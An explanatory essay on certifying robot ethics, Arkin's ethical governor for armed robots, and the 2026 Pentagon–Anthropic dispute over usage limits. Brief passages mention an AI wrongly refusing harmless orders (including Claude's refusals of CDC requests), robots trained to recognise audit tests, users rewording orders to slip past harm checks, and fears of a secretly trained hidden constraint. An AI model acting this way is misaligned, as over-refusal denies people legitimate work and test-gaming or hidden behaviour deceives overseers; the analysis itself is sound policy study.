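A coffee farmer's pay is a credence quality, meaning that shoppers cannot check it even after drinking the coffee. Most of a robot's morals are also credence qualities, so a dishonest seller can make the same claims about them as an honest one.

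An independent certifier can solve this problem by checking what the shopper cannot. Fair Trade's certifiers inspect farms, examine contracts and follow the coffee from grower to shop, and sellers may use the logo only if they meet every standard. The shopper then just has to look for the logo. Hainmueller and colleagues describe this as turning a credence quality into one that buyers can check before they pay.

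An auditor would find a robot harder to inspect than a farm. She would first need a precise standard, because "does not harm neighbours" could cover anything from poisoning a tree to vacuuming at midnight. She would then give the robot harmful orders and count how often it obeyed. To be 95% sure that it obeys fewer than 1 in 10,000 such orders, she would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. She could run most of them in simulation, but the results would be informative only if the test orders resembled those that owners give.

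She would have to keep the tests secret and change them often, or a maker could train the robot to recognise them, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised an emissions test. She would also have to confirm that the robots on sale run the software she tested, and test again after each important update, because a tiny change to the code can undo a robot's ethics and invalidate its certificate. She would need to find out whether owners can switch the constraint off. Buyers would also want to know how often the robot refuses harmless orders, since a robot that refused everything would pass all 30,000 tests.

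### How labels fail

A label can be truthful and still mislead. "Cage-free" hens live without cages but may never go outdoors, though some shoppers probably imagine that they do. Other labels are too vague to be false. *The Morally Informed Consumer*, a law article about egg labels, includes the supermarket Wegmans' slogan "Food You Feel Good About" in its discussion of misleading claims. A claim that a robot was "designed with care for your community" would be just as hard to challenge in court.

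A label can also describe a process accurately without showing that the process does any good. Hainmueller and colleagues note that researchers had only crudely assessed whether Fair Trade helps farmers, partly because farmers who join may already differ from those who don't. Similarly, a certifier might confirm that a robot checks every order against a list of harms, even though owners have learned to get around the list by rewording their orders.

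If makers choose and pay the auditors who certify their products, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Governments can pay or license the auditors instead, but they would then have to agree on the standard. Even a good label doesn't help shoppers who don't recognise it, and most Americans in that 2007 survey didn't recognise Fair Trade's.

### From coffee to robots

Read cautiously, this evidence suggests that a minority of buyers will pay a modest premium to spare others harm if they can see the claim and the product works just as well. The evidence that buyers need to see the claim is strong, because the same certified coffee sold less when the label didn't mention Fair Trade. It is less certain that only a minority will pay. That fits the egg buyers, but French Roast buyers apparently accepted the premium, and French Roast sold almost twice as much as the blend. Shoppers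 might also accept more than a modest premium, but the stores never tested this by charging $2.

It is also unclear how a premium on coffee would translate to a robot. The French Roast premium was about 8%, which would be $1,600 on a $20,000 robot. A household that drinks a pound of coffee a week pays $52 extra a year, or $260 over five years. Someone willing to pay that in small amounts to help farmers might not pay $1,600 at once to spare his neighbours harm.

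The second condition is harder for a robot to meet. Fair Trade coffee is as useful to the buyer as other coffee, but a robot that refuses harmful orders will sometimes refuse harmless ones. Suppose a buyer would pay $260 for five years of a constraint that made no mistakes, but the robot wrongly refuses him twice a year and each refusal costs him $20. The mistakes cost him $200 over the five years, so the constraint is worth only $60 to him. If the robot made three mistakes a year, he would prefer one without the constraint.

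The people most willing to pay for the constraint would tend to be those least likely to harm their neighbours. It might still stop a kind owner's teenage son, or the owner himself on a bad day, but most of the danger comes from people who would buy a robot without it. A law requiring the constraint would cover those buyers too, and the egg votes suggest that people who wouldn't pay for it might still vote to require it. However, Californians were voting to restrain farmers, and American drivers were much less tolerant of the seat-belt interlock, which restrained the drivers themselves.

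## Why a military might refuse an ethical weapon, and why it might want one

Unlike drivers and egg buyers, who could do much as they liked until a law was passed, armed forces already have laws that limit whom they may kill, and many train their soldiers to obey them. A weapon with an ethical constraint could help an army keep to these rules, which gives it a reason to buy one that ordinary consumers lack. But an army also has a reason not to buy one, because the constraint could get people on its own side killed by stopping the weapon from firing when they need it to.

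### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for such a weapon is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed with funding from the US Army. This software checks an armed robot's intended actions against the laws of war and blocks any action that would break them. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it as a bolt-on part between the software that decides what the robot will do and the machinery that carries it out. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits.

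The robot's ordinary software first proposes an action, such as bombing a group of enemy soldiers. The governor turns the robot's sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is close to a hospital". It then compares these statements with a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when to fire. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement and describe the targets that the robot must attack.

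If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none applies, it checks for an obligation to attack and blocks the attack if it finds none, so permission alone is never enough for the robot to fire. If it finds one, it searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If that harm would still be too great for a target of that importance, the robot does not fire. The governor also reports to the operator which rule the attack would have broken.

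Arkin's group tried this in a simulator, with a drone programmed to attack every enemy it identified. The table shows how the checks applied to two of its missions.

| Check | Fighters at a funeral | Convoy near a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Has the drone identified an enemy? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the enemy in an area where the mission allows attacks? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a prohibition apply? | Yes, because they are in a cemetery | No, if the bomb spares the hospital |
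| Do the rules of engagement require an attack? | Not checked | Yes |
| Is there an acceptable weapon and release point? | Not checked | Yes |
| Result | Blocked | Allowed |

The convoy had a hospital to its west, a crowded block of flats to its north and a taxi to its south. The researchers' invented figures gave a missile a 20% chance of destroying the convoy and a bomb a 90% chance. A bomb released from some points would have damaged the hospital, so the governor rejected those points and found one that spared both buildings. The people in the taxi might still have died, but the governor permitted the strike because its rules, like the laws of war, allow some civilian deaths if the target is important enough.

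The funeral scenario was based on a real event in 2006, when American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The governor's refusal to attack therefore matched a decision that the American military, its most likely buyer, had already made without it.

Both simulations assumed that the drone could tell fighters from civilians. Arkin and colleagues admitted that the technology of the time couldn't do this in most situations, though they expected machines to eventually do it better than people. Until then, the governor can't protect a farmer whom the sensors have misidentified as a fighter.

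### Who takes responsibility

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a second piece of software, which records who is responsible for each mission. Before the robot sets out, the operator must read every obligation that would make it kill, tick a box for each one, and type their name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, one person can stop the robot from firing at any time. Arkin compared this to "a big red button" in an interview with Communications of the ACM. Overriding the governor to make the robot fire is much harder. The operator has to tick off each prohibition he is about to break, and two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must each enter a code. The system then sends a record to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think it may be wiser to leave out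 this override, so that the robot can only err by not firing.

Suppose the convoy had parked against the hospital wall, so that every release point would damage the building. The robot would refuse and give the hospital as the reason. The captain in charge might know that the enemy was shooting from the hospital's windows, and a hospital used that way can lose its legal protection. He and his colonel could enter their codes and order the strike, and the lawyers would immediately receive both names.

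The evidence that this improves anyone's conduct is very thin. In the one test that Arkin and colleagues describe, a researcher posing as a new user prepared two missions, and the software showed him the right rules. Real officers might tick the boxes without reading what they are confirming.

### What a general might say against it

A military's obvious objection to an ethical robot is that it might refuse a legitimate order. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot can see through walls and detects many children inside, so it refuses, although the order was legitimate as far as the commander knew. Lin and colleagues ask whether the army should defer to the commander or the robot, and who would be responsible for what happened next. They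 also note that soldiers might refuse more orders if robots could.

In this case the robot has helped the commander, who would presumably want to know about the children. Armies also accept some refusals already. Arkin and colleagues point out that soldiers have to obey only lawful orders, and think that a robot should refuse unlawful ones too.

Mistaken refusals are a better reason not to buy the robot. In Arkin's prototype, the rule protecting cultural sites blocks any attack on a target near one, although a site can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it. Suppose officers propose 1,000 strikes, of which 10 are unlawful and would each kill five civilians. A governor blocks nine of the 10, saving 45 civilians. It also wrongly blocks 2% of the lawful strikes, or about 20, and one in five of those mistakes lets the enemy kill a soldier, so the army loses about four soldiers.

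An army that cared only about its own soldiers would leave the governor out. An army that valued a civilian at even a tenth of a soldier would want it, because 45 civilians would then count for slightly more than four soldiers. The civilians are third parties, like the neighbour with the pear tree, but the army has promised by treaty to consider them.

Another part of Arkin's design could disarm the robot in the middle of a battle. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its forecast. If it has killed more civilians than it forecast, it adds to a running score that Arkin and colleagues call "guilt", though they don't claim that the robot feels any. As the score rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score, it can't fire at all until officers have reviewed what happened. In one simulated mission, a robot forecast no civilian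 deaths and then killed two civilians and badly damaged a building.

A commander under attack would hate to lose a weapon this way. But he has reason to distrust a robot whose forecasts keep turning out wrong, because its next bomb could land on his own men. Arkin's design also makes the score rise more slowly on important missions, and lets operators lift the restriction if they take responsibility for doing so.

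### Hospitals as hiding places

Enemies will also learn what the robot refuses to do. If it never fires near a hospital, they can position themselves beside one. Lin and colleagues raise related dangers, such as an enemy learning how to trigger a robot's emergency off switch. They also note that a robot that readily holds its fire is easier to capture, and that such robots can cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars.

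An enemy could exploit an ethical robot's restrictions, but he can already exploit the laws of war, which are public, when he fights human soldiers. A robot that follows the same laws gives him little extra help, except that it may be more predictable. If he learns that it won't fire within 100 metres of a hospital, he can station himself 90 metres away, whereas he can't be sure what a frightened 19-year-old soldier will do. The army could make this harder by keeping the distance secret and varying it. A weapon stricter than the law would help the enemy more, because each extra restriction gives him something else to exploit.

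### Speed

Armies often want robots because they react faster than people, and Lin and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks if a person has to watch every shot. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and appears 3 kilometres away arrives in ten seconds, which is too soon for two officers to read a warning and enter their codes.

The objection applies mostly to waiting for human approval, not to ethical constraints. A computer can check a list of prohibitions far faster than an officer can read it, and Arkin would have most of the reading done before the mission. The weapons that must act fastest also tend to need the fewest ethical constraints. Lin and colleagues give the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires without waiting for anyone's approval, but its targets are incoming missiles, which have no civilians on board.

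An ethical constraint may delay a weapon's delivery to soldiers because lawyers and engineers have more to examine, and buyers can be impatient. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Under the memo, delivering a weapon counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November.

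### A robot that tells

A robot with cameras can record what soldiers do and report it. Lin and colleagues expect this to deter atrocities, but they worry it could weaken trust within a unit. Soldiers who know they are being filmed may hesitate to back each other up, even when doing so would be right, because they can't be sure how their actions will look afterwards.

The army is the buyer and its soldiers are the users, so it may want the recordings for the same reason some companies want speed limiters in their vans. It has reason to be suspicious. Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour, and about 10% said they had mistreated a civilian unnecessarily.

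The army would probably stop supporting the recordings if they could expose the army itself. Arkin's design sends the record of an override to international authorities as well as to the army's own lawyers. A defence ministry could easily accept everything else in the design and remove the international authorities from the list of recipients.

### Whose morality it is

A general may also ask why a software company should decide what his weapons will do, since the company answers to its shareholders and he answers to a government that voters can remove. If the company's engineers add their own limits, they in effect join the chain of command without being members of the military.

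This objection doesn't apply to Arkin's governor if the supplier builds it as designed, because the military that buys it sets its rules. Military lawyers help write the rules of engagement, and officers can change them for each mission. The supplier still has to translate the rules into code, and Arkin and colleagues want the people who write that code to take responsibility for it.

The objection is much stronger against a limit that the supplier chose and the buyer can't remove, which was the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. The supplier can reply that a company free to refuse to sell weapons is also free to set conditions on their sale. The buyer has a real grievance only if the supplier hid the conditions or if he can't find another supplier.

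### The pressure to field robots early

Lin and colleagues describe seven "market forces" behind military robots and the need for robot ethics. The most powerful is that robots are useful. By 2007 the United States had reportedly sent more than 5,000 to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had dealt with 10,000 roadside bombs. Such bombs had caused over 40% of American casualties in Iraq since 2003.

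In 2000, Congress also passed a law requiring a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. A robot built only to be useful counts toward such a deadline as much as an ethical one, and takes less time to build. Lin and colleagues feared a "rush to market" in which the first robots would have poor ethical controls and kill people by mistake. The Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems from 2007 to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

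The other five forces are soldiers' misconduct, failures of military robots, failures of civilian computer systems, the unpredictability of complex software, and a public that had grown up with films about murderous robots. These give the military reasons to be careful, but mainly after something has gone wrong, whereas a deadline or an enemy attack creates pressure from the start.

The pressure continued on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic weapons across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

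Unlike the customers in earlier cases, a defence ministry is often the only large buyer in its country. The two robot companies each left out the constraint for fear of losing buyers to the other, but if a ministry insisted on it, none of its suppliers could gain by leaving it out. However, the ministry could not make the same demand of its enemies' suppliers.

### Why an army might pay for it

Soldiers who commit war crimes, and the officers who order them, can go to prison. A government also loses support at home and abroad when such crimes are reported. Lin and colleagues argue that robots would help prevent them because robots don't get angry, frightened or tired, and don't seek revenge for dead friends.

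That is a good argument for robots, but only part of it is an argument for ethical ones. A purely useful robot doesn't get angry either, but it will carry out an unlawful order that an angry soldier might at least think about. Arkin and colleagues used a video in which an American helicopter fired on three insurgents, killing two and wounding the third. Somebody then told the pilot to kill the wounded man. A purely useful robot would have done it. Arkin's governor would have treated a man too badly wounded to fight as a noncombatant, and asked nearby troops to take him prisoner. An army therefore needs the ethical constraint if it is worried about its officers' orders, but not if it is only worried about its soldiers' tempers.

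An army's most selfish reason to want a weapon that can refuse is to prevent friendly fire. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. Even an army that cared nothing for strangers would have reason to pay for a weapon that avoids such accidents. Preventing them is strictly a matter of safety rather than ethics, but the same equipment can serve both, just as the vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds could also have saved its owner's ring. Sensors that recognise a friendly soldier may also help the robot recognise a child, and Arkin's prototype counts both friendly and civilian casualties when it estimates the damage from a strike.

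An army that hopes to win over the local population also has a selfish reason to spare civilians. Suppose one strike would kill four fighters and six civilians, and that for every two civilians killed, one grieving relative joins the enemy. The enemy would lose four fighters and gain three, a net loss of one. A more careful strike that killed three fighters and two civilians would leave the enemy with a net loss of two, even though it killed fewer fighters. This reason is weaker for an army that plans to leave soon, or that thinks terror will stop the relatives from joining the enemy.

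Allies may also insist on limits. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, reports that 196 states have signed the Geneva Conventions, but only 174, 169 and 79 have ratified the three later protocols. Allies may therefore have different obligations, and one with stricter obligations could refuse to share its bases or intelligence with a force whose robots would violate them. A governor could help, because officers can load the strictest partner's rules before a joint mission. It is hard to predict how often allies would make this a condition.

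Commanders also need to know what a weapon will do before they deploy it. Lin and colleagues point out that programs with millions of lines of code can behave in ways that no single programmer could predict. A short list of fixed prohibitions rules out some of the worst surprises if the sensors work, though it doesn't make the rest of the robot's behavior predictable. Arkin's design also doesn't let the robot rewrite its ethical rules during a mission, for the sake of predictability.

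Some evidence suggests that militaries will give up autonomy to keep control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can find and track targets by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still had to make the final decision to attack. But Just Security adds that such policies often reflect the limits of the technology, so commanders may ask for less control once they trust the drone more. Keeping the decision for a person is also different from letting a machine refuse.

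### Obeying the law and going beyond it

All these reasons are stronger grounds for wanting a weapon that obeys the law than for wanting one with further scruples. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break important laws for them. A ruler who wants to do something illegal has always needed soldiers and officials to carry it out, and some of them refuse. If obedient machines replaced them, he would no longer need their cooperation.

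A law-following weapon prevents only actions that its buyer had no right to take. This makes it easier to sell to a general who intends to stay within the law. A general who doesn't won't buy it, despite needing the constraint most, and the same problem arises with household robots.

Arkin and colleagues describe four ways a robot could show more restraint than the law requires. It could refuse to carry out a dishonourable attack, or one that would create enemies after the war. It could look for an alternative to shooting at child soldiers, whom the law may allow soldiers to fight in self-defence. It could also aim to keep civilian deaths below the level the law tolerates, even at some disadvantage.

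They propose a score that separates legal requirements from these scruples. A weapon gets 0 if its proposed use would be illegal, 1 if it meets the legal minimum, and a higher number if it does better. Letters show what else it can do. An A means that it tries to reduce civilian deaths further, a B that it respects honour, a C that it considers whether the war itself is just, and a D that it can help soldiers with difficult choices.

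Buyers could use these grades as shoppers use a label on coffee. Many armies might pay for an A, since sparing civilians can serve their own interests. It is hard to imagine a defence ministry paying for a C if that meant the weapon might refuse to take part in an invasion.

The line between law and moral scruple is less clear in practice. Lin and colleagues ask whether an army that must minimise civilian harm may kill five civilians to reach one senior enemy commander. The rule doesn't specify a number, but a robot may need one. Whoever chooses five instead of two makes a moral decision, even if the weapon is marketed as merely following the law.

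### What militaries have paid for and required

The American military has paid for a good deal of research on ethical weapons. The Army funded Arkin's governor and the Navy funded the report by Lin and colleagues. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then set up a programme called ASIMOV, after the author of the three laws of robotics, and asked for proposals in January 2024. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. Arkin's scoring system comes from DARPA-funded work he did with colleagues at Penn State University and the arms maker Lockheed Martin.

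Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* explains that ASIMOV develops tests of how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a machine is to do it, not the machines or their software. Arkin and colleagues plan to run a weapon through many simulated versions of the same mission, such as the attack on the convoy, and score what it does.

Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months. If the work began when DARPA announced the contracts, it should finish around the end of 2026. The tests could matter a great deal, because an army can't demand a quality it can't measure. But a weapon with a poor score could still win a contract unless someone makes a good score a condition of sale.

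The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the original version neither banned such weapons nor required a human to approve each shot. Instead, anyone in the department who wanted to develop one had to get it through a demanding review by senior officials, unless it qualified for an exemption.

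The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits. Weapons must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase American diplomats have called deliberately flexible. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the department to limit its use of waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

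In July 2026 Just Security reported that a presidential memorandum had directed the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed by late October, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The memorandum also directs the government to "responsibly accelerate" its use of AI in war.

Britain has a similar policy. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its Ministry of Defence said there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon as it works, or only setting its limits beforehand.

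Both governments chose to restrain the people who approve and use weapons, and neither requires a weapon that can refuse them. A government also keeps more freedom this way. The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, but not a limit that a supplier has trained into a machine or written into a contract. That may be why it objects to a supplier's limits more than to its own.

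## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon had to decide whether to keep buying an AI system it liked from a supplier that restricted its use. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

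These limits were in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude, and it couldn't change a model or shut it down after delivery.

The two limits caused no trouble for a long time. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Anthropic says it heard only praise for Claude's performance. In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

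On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. This is a safety objection that would no longer apply if the model became reliable enough.

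He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to profile one person from records the government may lawfully buy. Profiling 300 million Americans would keep 150,000 analysts busy for a year, so nobody does it. If a model could build each profile for ten cents, profiling the whole country would cost $30 million. Expense would no longer protect people, even though the law had not changed. A promise to use Claude only lawfully does not address this worry, which becomes more serious as models improve.

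Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose. But it accepted that the military makes military decisions. Amodei said the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

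The surveillance limit protected only Americans, although any foreigner whose messages Claude helped to analyse was also a third party.

### The department's reasons

The department said it wanted to do neither of the things Anthropic had barred. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

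The Pentagon objected to a company being able to forbid certain uses of its AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that authority over the military belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

A buyer can reasonably object to a limit on something it doesn't plan to do. Suppose the department thought there was a 2% chance that a future war would make one of the barred uses worth $10 billion to it. The limit would then cost it $200 million on average, as much as the whole agreement. But the people the limit protects would have the most reason to want it in such a war.

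The department also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An officer with a missile ten seconds away would not have time to call. The officer could still have fired, since Anthropic had no means of interfering, but a department that takes its contracts seriously should not have to plan on breaking them.

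It also pointed to tasks that Claude had declined. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its requests. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the fix. The refusals were mistakes, like those that annoyed drone pilots who had permission to fly, and they are a fair reason for a military to test a model carefully before relying on it.

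Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the job should be done at all. Amodei told the department that the company didn't object to the use, and nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it.

The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow the company's "moral and policy judgments". Unusually, the buyer was worried that a product might contain an ethical constraint the seller had not advertised. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but a test can easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

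Anthropic could not have removed this fear by accepting "all lawful uses", because a dishonest supplier could hide such a constraint whatever contract it had signed. The fear also applies to Anthropic's rivals. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, and said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

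Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which lets officials exclude it from contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits, arguing that it was essential to national security.

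Those threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too valuable to give up. They make more sense as ways to pressure a supplier.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

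Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Officials had rarely used these powers, and an early analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported case, from September 2025. On 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. They did not reach one, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March while she considered the case. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

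The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Judge Lin held that it covers secret attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Anthropic had explained its objections for months and then offered to help the Pentagon switch to a competitor, which a saboteur would not usually do.

Judge Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for what it said, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the limits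 for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

Michael also warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no way to do this, the government dropped the claim and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned new version.

The department also followed poor procedure. The law requires it to consider milder measures first, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had. Its regulations require its intelligence chief to assess the risk, but Michael did the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand, which violated its right to due process. The government conceded that no law authorised the order that military suppliers stop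 dealing with Anthropic altogether.

Judge Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's freedom to offer its product on its own terms and to argue for those terms in public. She said the department was still free to choose another supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling

The other case went to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the second designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

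At the hearing in May, two of the three judges worried that AI is unpredictable. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

The law in this case, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to a summary in the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that this law didn't require one.

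The Associated Press (2026) quotes Katsas as saying the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. The majority also allowed Hegseth to drop Claude entirely, rather than spend time and money working out which uses were safe to keep.

On this reading, a supplier manipulates a product by training any moral limit into it, however good the supplier's reasons. The National Law Review's summary warns that the reading also covers ordinary commercial features. A software company that can cut off customers who don't pay their bills could deny the government access, so it might count as a supply chain risk. A department head still has to find that excluding the company is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the majority was generous to Hegseth on both points.

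Judge Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. By the same reasoning, a park's ban on "cars, motorbikes and other vehicles" would not cover prams. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith.

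Her reading of the wording is more convincing. If "manipulate" only means to arrange or control, every engineer manipulates every product, and Congress had no need to mention sabotage or malice. The majority answered that the definition uses "manipulate" twice and that the word does not always imply bad intent. A soldier whose software won't work is in the same danger whether its maker was malicious or principled, but that is a reason to stop buying the software, which the department could do without this law.

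| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it have to hear Anthropic first? | Yes | No, a later hearing was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

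### Where the courts disagree

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since the wording differs, but they can't both be entirely right about why the government acted. The Washington majority found that the government had excluded Anthropic over the contract, noting that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Judge Lin thought the continued negotiations suggested the opposite, because nobody seeks a deal with a company they believe to be a saboteur.

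The two courts disagreed partly because they were considering different measures. The Washington court was considering only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain. A department that wanted no limits on its use of Claude might well have dropped it even if Amodei had never spoken to a journalist. Judge Lin was also considering Trump's order to every agency. That order is much harder to explain by a disagreement over a military contract, because it covered agencies with no military role, such as the one that oversees housing finance.

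The government told the Washington court in September that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic's victory in California therefore did not allow it to resume working with the Pentagon.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice the law requires, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation.

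A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026).

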